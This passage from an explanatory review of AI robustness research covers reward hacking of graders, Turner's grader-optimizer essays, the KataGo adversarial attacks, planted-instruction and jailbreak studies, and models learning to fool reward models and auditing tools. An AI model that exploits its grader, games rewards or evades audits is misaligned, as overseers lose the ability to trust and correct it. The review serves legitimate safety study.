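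Harm can also build up slowly. Christiano imagined a world so full of safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, and argued that AI could still do great damage there in small pieces that nobody understood. Retraining can correct this kind of harm only if the objective registers each small loss. But a disaster might need 100 preparations, each harmless by itself. Because Uₜ is defined assuming aligned behavior afterwards, the first 99 preparations barely reduce it, and the last one wipes it out. ρ is therefore enormous, even though a record of the first 99 steps would have looked perfectly safe.

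All of this assumes that developers can recognize bad decisions. Christiano admits that nobody can compute Uₜ, partly because the consequences of some decisions take years to appear. Buhl and colleagues show that with an imperfect objective, where the trained system still errs in a share ε′ of cases, the regret bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). With k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, the possible loss after a hundred million decisions is 2% of the value at stake, and further retraining can never bring it below 1%. The error rate ε′ may also grow during training, as it did when a model learned to exploit the Qwen grader.

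In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) find this problem in alignment research itself. Much of the work consists of judgments that have no clear test and that people tend to get wrong, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Training an AI to win reviewers' approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Other sciences often recover from mistakes through further experiments. Physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible "aether" until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. A mistaken safety assessment, however, could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

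Three of the four authors had also written the 2025 safety case, in which they hoped that alignment research could be a low-stakes use of AI. Their later argument makes that harder to believe, because a system with no access to the outside world can still do serious harm if people act on its conclusions.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

People improved steam engines by trial and error. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a hypothetical inventor who can learn from earlier steam-powered pumps but dies if the engine itself has a fault. The essay concludes that even a fairly easy problem may be fatal if the last step has to work the first time.

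Learning theory supports the distinction. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on trying all behaviors, which makes sense only if the learner can recover from every mistake. They study a learner whose payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. They multiply the payoffs because the learner has to avoid catastrophe in every round.

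Suppose that a system makes a million decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, while a perfect system would have none. Its average payoff is 99.9%, and its regret, added up in the usual way, is 1,000, the square root of the number of decisions. This is a good result by the standards of the low-stakes setting, but the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first 10,000 decisions is only about one in 22,000. For this reason, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets a much stricter goal, in which the total regret has to shrink toward zero as the number of decisions grows.

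Plaut and colleagues prove that in general a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But they also found that if the learner could master the mentor's way of deciding in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero. This helps the skeptics' case, because it shows that a risk of irreversible harm does not always require constant supervision. However, the learner can only expect to be about as safe as its mentor, and it is unclear who would mentor a system more capable than any person.

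### When to delegate to an imperfect system

People often delegate decisions that are neither trivial nor catastrophic to someone whose interests differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when it is rational to delegate such decisions to an AI. They weigh the AI's alignment against the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it.

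They prove that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision to an agent only if, once she knew its beliefs and values, she would agree with its preferences between any two actions. Delegating one kind of decision requires only that the agent do better, on average, over the problems likely to arise. The first standard corresponds to worst-case performance and the second to average-case performance, so a system can be good enough for one job without being good enough for all of them.

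In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can look in another box first and rule out one of the values, but he overvalues every payoff by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability. If Bob had no such bias, his information would raise Alice's average to 2.33. With the bias it falls to 1.92, so she should narrowly prefer to decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues use a different score, which gives a wider gap and the same verdict.)

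Delegating to a misaligned agent can be worthwhile if the agent has more options. In another example, Bob shares Alice's values and beliefs but has access to five boxes while she has only three, and his two extra boxes always yield a reward. He gains 1.9 on average and she gains 0.67, so she should delegate to him even if he keeps as much as 1.2 for himself. But the extra options can also include terrible ones. If one decision in 10,000 lost Alice 12,500, the whole advantage would disappear.

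These calculations depend on how often each problem comes up. An attacker who can choose the AI's inputs can change that and make the one-in-10,000 disaster happen every time. Good average performance therefore justifies delegating to the AI only where attackers cannot choose its inputs, or where the worst option available to it is tolerable.

People may also be wrong about how aligned an AI is. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory study, examines how such errors distort decisions to delegate. Experience can correct some of these errors. The extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes a person who repeatedly chooses between acting and delegating, and sees the result of each choice. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice, but according to the paper, people can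 learn less by trial and error as the stakes rise.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people can give a deployed system more reach while keeping small the harm it could do before its next correction. Cases where developers repaired a released system are evidence about k, the delay. They are much weaker evidence about ρ, because a failure that developers had time to repair was not an immediate and total catastrophe.

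## 2022: the argument that a well-motivated agent needs no robust grader

Retraining cannot make up for errors in the objective. In late 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner published three essays, the first with Garrett Baker, about what to do when nobody can remove those errors. He argued that developers should build agents that don't want to fool their grader, because he did not expect anyone to build a grader that a capable AI could not fool.

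In the design he criticizes, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores each plan by how well it would serve some goal, such as making diamonds. If training works perfectly and the actor cares only about high scores, it will make diamonds only as long as nothing else scores higher. The best plan for this actor is one that misleads the grader into giving an enormous score, so the actor has a reason to look for adversarial examples even if no outsider attacks the system.

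The actor can mislead the grader without tampering with any equipment. This is true even if the grader is hypothetical. For example, if a plan's score is the rating Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while, some plans would mislead him too. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter.

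He also noticed that easy goals don't seem to help, since a clever enough actor could exploit a grader for planting flowers just as it could exploit one for human values. This suggested to him that the difficulty comes from the design and not from the goals. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out one exception, a grader that gives full marks to a few plans written down in advance and none to any other plan. The actor then has nothing to exploit, but it can only carry out plans that people have already thought of.

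### The optimizer's curse

Turner's argument relies on a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. When someone scores several options with some error and picks the one with the highest score, that score is usually too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked.

Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score adds independent noise of the same size. The top-scored of three plans has an average score of 1.2 and an average true value of 0.6. The top-scored of 1,000 plans has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3, so the average error in the winning score grows from 0.6 to 2.3.

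A wider search still helps in this example, since the true value of the chosen plan rises too. Halving every score would make the estimates accurate, but it wouldn't change the ranking, so the same plan would win. Someone who discussed the curse with Turner concluded that knowing about it changes nothing, because the plan with the best predicted result is still the best choice.

Turner replied that a small error is very different from the largest error a search can find. Suppose one plan in a million gets a score of 100 from the grader but is really worth −100. A person who considers three plans will almost never find one. A search through ten million plans has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one, and will choose it if it does. Halving the scores doesn't help, because 50 still beats every correctly scored plan. A better correction might help, but a wide enough search would also select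 for errors in the correction. The pixel changes that fool image classifiers are errors of this kind.

Developers could try to weaken the search by having the actor accept any plan rated above some threshold, but Turner expected many bad plans to pass. Or they could have it choose at random from the best-rated share of some collection of plans, but this requires most of those best-rated plans to be good. Developers could instead make the grader smarter whenever the actor gets smarter. This relies on plans being easier to judge than to devise, which may not be true when the actor devises a plan to mislead the grader.

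### Evaluation-child and value-child

To explain the alternative, Turner imagines a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care either about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or about working hard and behaving well in themselves. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child. At first they act alike, and the mother is relieved either way.

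As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he learns how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher, so he studies less and spends more time there. Eventually he discovers that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of ten million, when she usually gives eight or nine. Value-child may be just as clever, but scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work, so he has no reason to do it.

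Turner's criticism applies to agents whose main or only aim is a high rating, not to every agent that rates its options. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but their aim is to have fun. Turner added this clarification after a reader objected that his argument worked only against simple graders that never change, ignore warning signs such as a plan's "sketchiness," and are applied to an enormous range of plans.

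The reader's objection still has some force. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described a grader that would be much harder to exploit. It would see each plan, the reasoning behind it, and perhaps the actor's whole training history. It would also reject any plan that made the actor much smarter without improving the grader to match. A defender of Turner's view answered that people would still be relying on a restraint that the agent wanted to get past, and that the restraint would have to hold for as long as the agent was in use. That is a good reason to prefer value-child if both are available, but it doesn't show that a careful grader must fail. Turner's 90% is a judgment about future systems, and no experiment supports it.

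### Imprecise values

Turner thinks of a value as a collection of influences on a person's decisions, each active in some situations. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of them, such as reaching for candy on sight or planning to get some when hungry. If the word "candy" stopped making the person's mouth water, they would still like candy. A grader has much less room for error, because a single plan with a wildly inflated score can make a powerful search go wrong.

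Shah agreed that a value can survive the loss of a small piece, but he worried that training would instill a different value. Developers might reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds that they mistook for real ones. Or the reward might strengthen an interest in pretty, transparent rocks, and the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz. He proposed an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah thought that instilling a goal exactly was about as unrealistic as building a perfect overseer, and that it wasn't obvious which approach would work better in practice.

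Turner replied that an agent's values don't have to be exact. One person may be fanatical about white diamonds and another about pink ones, but Turner expected superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. But Shah had not claimed that values must be perfect. He pointed out that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent it evaluates can't exploit its errors.

Turner's argument is convincing when an agent's values are incomplete, but less so when the agent values the wrong thing. An agent with a patchy interest in diamonds will probably still make some, while an agent that wants quartz will make none, however reliably it pursues its goal. Turner accepted that an AI with bad enough values would kill people. His design therefore removes the danger of an agent exploiting its grader, but developers still have to keep the agent from learning the wrong goals.

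### Values as guides for a search

Turner next claimed that values steer an agent's search but are not the search's objective. He sketched a program to show how this could work. The agent starts with an empty plan and considers five changes at a time. It accepts a change if the result is better according to its diamond value, and it continues until it can't find another improvement.

The program surprised Shah because it looked to him like an ordinary search for high scores, with the diamond value as the grader. Turner thought the agent's motive made it different. His agent wants diamonds, and a highly rated plan is a by-product of working toward them. It would not particularly want to carry out the highest-rated plan in existence. Shah never found a definition of "grader-optimizer" that included agents seeking human approval but excluded Turner's program.

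A good motive does not by itself make such a search safe. Attacks on image classifiers also work through a series of small changes, and they reach adversarial examples quickly. The source of the changes that Turner's agent considers might protect it. If it thinks only of sensible next steps, it will seldom come near a plan that fools it. Shah similarly argued that an agent that considers just two or three plans can't be assumed to be safer until someone explains where those plans come from.

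The claim also depends on whose point of view counts. The reader who had defended more complex graders observed that a programmer wants diamonds as she understands them. If the AI understands "diamond" a little differently, a plan it considers ingenious may be an exploit from her point of view. The AI would then be in conflict with the programmer, even though it has no internal conflict.

### Agents that protect their own values

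Turner expects capable agents to think about their own thinking and to avoid thoughts that would mislead them. In one of his stories, value-child hears his friends talking about a video game before class. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream through math, so he makes an excuse and walks away. Similarly, an AI that values diamonds could predict that imagining a highly persuasive superintelligence might trick it, and that being tricked would not produce diamonds, so it would think about better ways to make diamonds instead.

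Vivek Hebbar, who commented on the essays, described how this could work. An agent can evaluate the plan "search very widely and do whatever I rate highest." If it knows its ratings have flaws, it will expect the search to find them, so it will rate that plan poorly.

Such an agent can still make mistakes. A commenter, tailcalled, imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that this could happen, and claimed only that value-child would not go looking for such errors. Wei Dai objected that people fall for scams and invent cults while sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, but noted that in most of these cases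 someone else was promoting the idea.

Suppose again that one plan in a million is a trap, and that an agent considers a billion plans over its lifetime. It will meet about 1,000 traps, and if its caution catches 99% of them, about ten will get through. An agent that wants high scores would be far less safe, because it would choose the first trap it found. Turner's argument establishes that difference, but how safe value-child is in absolute terms depends on how common the traps are and how good his caution is.

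Shah also described an agent that reaches the limits of its values through ordinary work. It runs huge numbers of diamond factories and finds a method that saves energy but adds impurities. At that scale even a 0.001% gain in efficiency matters, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. The pursuit of efficiency keeps bringing the agent to cases where its concept of a diamond may be wrong, even though it isn't trying to deceive itself.

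Wei Dai also worried that an AI that avoided wide searches would lose to a competitor that searched widely. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches everywhere must spend effort defending its judgment against whatever it finds.

Outsiders can still fool a well-motivated agent. Turner expected value-child to be fooled if someone who wanted him to stop working hard controlled what he saw and heard. His argument therefore applies to graders and planning, and gives no reason to worry less about jailbreaks.

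### The signal that instills the value

Turner's criticism concerns what a finished agent wants, and it does not rule out using a grader in training. He himself proposes rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds. On his account, the reward shapes the model's habits without becoming its goal.

Shah asked why this would instill the right value. If the agent puts a picture of a diamond in front of its camera and developers reward it by mistake, they are training it to produce pictures. Preventing that takes much of the same work as building a good grader. Shah expected to use debate, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and similar methods whichever kind of agent he was aiming for. Turner agreed that training methods like debate would produce agents with goals of their own rather than grader-optimizers. He still thought the distinction was a reason to work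 less on graders that nobody can exploit and more on how rewards change what a model does.

He also thought the remaining problem was much easier, because rewards would have to be accurate only in situations that actually arise, and only until the AI could steer its own training. The grader in his two-part design has to be accurate on every plan the actor could think of.

This is a real reduction, but ordinary training can also exploit a grader's errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a helper model more likely to be exploited when it directly supplies the training signal. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that developers using reinforcement learning must design tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking. The empty sentence that earned full marks from the Qwen grader is an example of reward hacking. Such cases show that using a grader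 only in training does not make it safe, though how robust a reward model must be for training to succeed is a separate question.

They don't show what the trained models wanted. A model that repeats an empty sentence may have learned a habit without caring about scores, as Turner's account of reward would suggest. Neither the essays nor the replies report an experiment comparing an agent trained to want high evaluations with one trained to want the thing itself. Such an experiment would be hard because, on Turner's account, the two agents would behave alike until they were capable enough to exploit the grader. His main evidence is that people care about things directly and seldom try to deceive themselves about them. Wei Dai's examples also come from people.

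### Do models learn the wrong concepts?

Rewarding an AI for diamonds may not help if its concept of a diamond is wrong. In 2024, readers of the forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* debated whether adversarial examples show that models learn the wrong concepts. One worry, which Turner shared, was that a function that is right about almost all natural inputs may be unsafe for guiding an enormous search, because the search will produce inputs unlike any natural ones.

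One participant cited an experiment from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. The task was to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million test points. But its learned boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so parts of the boundary lay inside the small sphere or outside the large one.

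Suppose the network classifies a point as being on the small sphere when the sum of aᵢxᵢ² over all dimensions is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if each coefficient aᵢ is between about 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. Now suppose there are 500 dimensions, and half the coefficients are 1.1 and the other half 0.4, so all of them are outside this range. A random point has its length spread over all the dimensions, so the sum depends on the average coefficient, 0.75. The sum is about 0.75 on the small sphere and 1.27 on the large one, so the network classifies random points on both correctly. But a point on the small sphere that lies along an axis with coefficient 1.1 gives a sum of 1.1, and the network misclassifies it. Random testing would almost never find such a point, but a search would find it easily.

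This result supports both sides of the debate about Turner's argument. It shows that a model can pass every ordinary test with a mistaken concept, so developers could instill the wrong value without knowing it, but also that a mistaken concept can work very well as long as nothing searches for its flaws, which is what Turner says about value-child.

Other readers doubted that the spheres were a good guide to real categories. One gave the example of business plans, where a tiny change can turn a profit into a loss, so there may be no smooth boundary to learn and a robust classifier may be impossible. Another replied that some function from plans to profits exists, however irregular, and that the failure to learn it is a limitation of current tools. If the first reader is right, no agent, whether or not it is a neural network, could have fully reliable judgment about questions like these.

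Adversarial training would be hard to apply to such questions. For images, researchers can assume that a tiny change doesn't change the label, but no similar rule covers plans for changing the world. Asking people to label each plan would be slow and would expose any errors in their judgment.

The participants also disagreed about how much scale had already corrected models' concepts. Image models had tended to recognize objects by texture, whereas people rely mostly on shape. One participant cited a vision model with 22 billion parameters that followed shape in 87% of test cases where shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96% for people. Adversarial examples still fooled models like this one, but the participant expected its mistakes to look less strange to people. Another suspected that researchers had deliberately worked to improve the shape score, in which case the improvement might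 not be due to size alone.

The figures measure what a model recognizes, whereas Turner's argument is about what an agent pursues. His argument requires training to produce a concept accurate enough to guide an agent through new situations, even though it would fail under a deliberate search for its errors. Neither debate produced a measurement of whether training does this.

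## 2022 onward: do more capable systems become robust by themselves?

Adversarial examples may be the mistakes of systems that have not learned their task well enough. People don't need special training to ignore a few altered pixels in a picture of a cat, and a model whose concepts were as good as a person's might not need it either. If so, ordinary progress in AI will remove the weakness without direct work on robustness. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute recalled that when he entered the field, people had this hope and thought slightly smarter models might understand a situation well enough to refuse harmful requests.

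Attackers get better tools as AI improves, so more capable systems will become robust enough by themselves only if their robustness grows faster than attackers' ability to find weaknesses. Their robustness also has to reach the level their job requires, which is much higher for a system that could help someone build a weapon than for one that recommends films.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In Go, every opponent is trying to beat the program, so playing well on average should mean playing well against an adversary. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed any weakness that was easy to find. It also looks ahead before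 each move, so it can correct a wrong initial evaluation of the board. The attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The team trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it started against older versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

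The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary against the patched program. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, this adversary learned to win 97% of games against a version that looked ahead far enough to be superhuman. It wins by leading KataGo into positions where it fails to protect a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the adversary then captures.

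The adversary is a poor Go player and loses even to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but even with ten million search steps per move it lost 72% of its games against the adversary.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They had reason to expect success, because amateurs can learn to avoid the attack from a short explanation and Go has no basic conflict between playing well and playing robustly.

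The developer's defense produced a version of KataGo that never lost to the original adversary. But after further training with 8% of the computing power spent on the defense, the adversary won 92% of the time. Another adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture.

Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race, training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The final version of KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, but not the next one. To find out whether KataGo's network design had caused the flaw, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. It played at about the level of the best humans and was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

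| Program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
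| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary almost always lost once KataGo searched 4,096 steps, a setting at which the undefended program had been easily beaten. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing power. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster methods for finding attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

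These results show that superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness, at least in a narrow system. A skeptic can reply that KataGo had only faced opponents that played like itself. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is a cause of the weakness, since it may do little to make a program explore unusual positions. Language models learn from far more varied material, so they might not have such large blind spots.

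### Larger language models

Developers often release a language model in several sizes, so researchers can test whether size alone brings robustness. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary email. They then took texts that a model had classified correctly, added a short string of tokens chosen by a search, and counted how often the model's answer changed.

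On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Size helped most clearly in a test of whether Qwen models would refuse harmful requests, where every increase in size made the model more robust. Unlike the classifiers, these models had gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it.

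Their experiments with adversarial training support that explanation. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, though they needed more computing power. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the message to slightly before the end. But when the attacker put the text at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. Greater capability seems to make work on robustness more productive, but not unnecessary.

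### More time to reason

A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this makes it harder to fool. They varied the reasoning time of o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. A longer passage made the attack stronger, but at any given length, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also defeated most attacks that planted instructions on a web page the model was reading.

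This is some of the best evidence for the skeptics' hope. Longer reasoning doesn't trade ordinary performance for robustness, since it generally improves a model's ordinary answers too.

Extra reasoning did not help when an automated attacker could rephrase requests for harmful information. The attacker could remove any sign of a harmful purpose and ask for general information on the same subject, and it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time to think but still needs someone to write the law.

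Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break the model at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Roughly doubling the number of attempts is useful, but the effect is much smaller than on arithmetic, where the attack success rate fell toward zero.

Wu and Xiang (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust if the attacker can't see the reasoning, but less robust if the attacker can. This could happen if each step had a small chance of containing something harmful. At 0.1% per step, a model would reveal something harmful about 10% of the time over 100 steps and about 63% of the time over 1,000.

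*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example from training on adversarial examples. This may explain why results differ so much between models. It also suggests that longer reasoning can add to direct work on robustness but can't replace it.

### Capability and robustness across companies

Davies presented data from a competition in which people attacked many companies' models. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but capability, measured by a test of hard science questions called GPQA, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

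Davies attributes most of the recent gains to companies' targeted investment in filters and additional training. His best evidence comes from a single model. His team took about five hours to break it on biological misuse, where companies had concentrated their efforts, but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Capability can't explain the difference, because the model was equally capable in both cases.

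The R² is weaker evidence than it looks. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of the same size from a competition the institute sponsored. The two figures may therefore come from the same data. The competition covered only 13 models, so its result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. All the models were also fairly capable, which makes any effect of capability harder to detect.

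Other comparisons have given similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and found little connection between a model's robustness and its size, capability or reasoning time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks of 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. The test could not separate the best models in the smaller group, because about half of them refused every request.

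*AgentPerturb* (2026) examined how ten AI agents handled disruptions that were not designed as attacks. On average, the three most capable agents lost less than half as much performance as the others. But on one set of tasks, one DeepSeek model lost more than ten times as much performance as another DeepSeek model of almost equal capability.

The connection between capability and robustness is often clearer within one developer's models, which are more likely to share a training method. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that vulnerability falls steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families, but that size does not reliably predict vulnerability across families.

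However, newer models from the same company are not always more robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with two automated attack methods. The attacks succeeded on 5.76% of harmful requests with Opus 4.8 and 2.72% with Fable 5, but on 8.19% with Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1.

The dispute is about what would happen to robustness if capability kept rising and nobody worked on robustness directly. Comparisons of released models can't settle this, because companies improve both at once. Howe and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested classifiers before adversarial training. Larger classifiers were more robust on some tasks but not on others.

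### Whether attackers improve faster

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the compute the attacker needed grew more slowly than the defender's. If it grew with the square root of the defender's compute, for example, an attacker would need only 41% more when the defender doubled theirs. An attacker who also doubled their compute would then have more than they needed to keep the 2% success rate.

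Larger models took more compute to attack at every level of defense, though. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This is a reasonable case for long-run optimism, but it extrapolates from spam classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters and assumes that developers continue adversarial training.

Attackers can also use better AI. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of language models in which one model tried to jailbreak the other. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A company would gain some protection if its models stayed well ahead of those available to attackers, but equal progress on both sides would not widen the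 gap.

The Go results show that even a wide capability lead may not be enough to protect a system. KataGo's adversary was a far weaker player, but it could practice against a copy of KataGo until it found an attack that worked. The models in the jailbreaking study imitated human testers, who try different wordings, and success at that seems to depend more on general ability. A capability lead may therefore provide less protection when attackers can practice freely.

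### The level of robustness needed

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of about 200 attempts to succeed against Claude and 12 against Gemini. These figures probably exaggerate the danger of a single attempt, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to find.

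Whether 200 attempts is enough protection depends on the attacker. Someone who hides instructions in thousands of emails can expect several to work, but an attacker who needs a long series of harmful answers from one account may never finish if they lose the account after a few failures.

More capable models also need to be more robust, because they lose less of their ability when jailbroken, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. A failure rate that was tolerable in a chatbot with little dangerous knowledge may be unacceptable in its successor, even if the successor is harder to fool.

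By December 2025, Davies and his team had broken every model they had tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that human experts and attack algorithms can consistently get around the safeguards of frontier systems. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the four frontier models in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests withstood attack. The other two were broken, so being at the frontier was not enough by itself to make a model robust.

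## 2023: does training on a learned reward model require a robust one?

The training process can also act as an adversary, as the collapse of the Qwen grader showed. FAR.AI's March 2023 paper, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, based the strongest case for robustness on this problem. It distinguishes the main system, which people eventually want to use, from the helper systems used to train or check it. Most alignment methods rely on helpers, and many of these methods reward the main system for fooling its helper.

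The essay treats a main system that outsiders can fool as a lesser concern. If that system had good goals, it would not necessarily be dangerous, and it might be able to fix its own weaknesses. But a helper that gives the wrong rewards could leave the main system with bad goals.

### Which helpers are easiest to exploit

FAR.AI rated five kinds of alignment method on whether the main system would have the ability and the incentive to exploit its helper. The ability depends on the main system's computing power and its access to the helper. It might have only rough information about how the helper works, or it might be able to query the helper or even read its parameters. The incentive is greatest when the helper supplies the reward.

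| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

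These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone, gets a high risk rating because the main system is still rewarded for satisfying the overseer. Imitation learning rewards a model only for matching the examples, so the model gains nothing by fooling anyone, but its performance is limited to about human level.

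Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome that limit. A model that imitates people answers a hard question by asking copies of itself to answer parts of it, and developers then train a new model to imitate the combined answer. The copies have the same weaknesses, so each is well placed to exploit the others, but each also has an incentive to avoid questions that would cause the others to make mistakes.

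Auditing tools examine a model without rewarding it, so training doesn't directly teach the model to fool them. But a company is unlikely to discard an expensive model because it fails one check. If the company adjusts the training and tries again until the model passes, it may end up selecting a model that fools the tools.

FAR.AI did not expect researchers to solve robustness in time to remove these risks. It gave a 20% chance that they would do so before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. Solving it meant only that attackers could not cause a catastrophe in practice. FAR.AI therefore preferred research on fault-tolerant methods, which work even when a helper has flaws. For example, developers could keep the main system from querying its auditors, or return the main system to an earlier version whenever they improve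 the helper.

### Gleave and Greenblatt on fresh feedback

In the comments on the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed its claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the main model on a reward model's scores. Developers can do this offline, using a fixed set of human comparisons between answers, or online, with people comparing the main model's latest answers during training.

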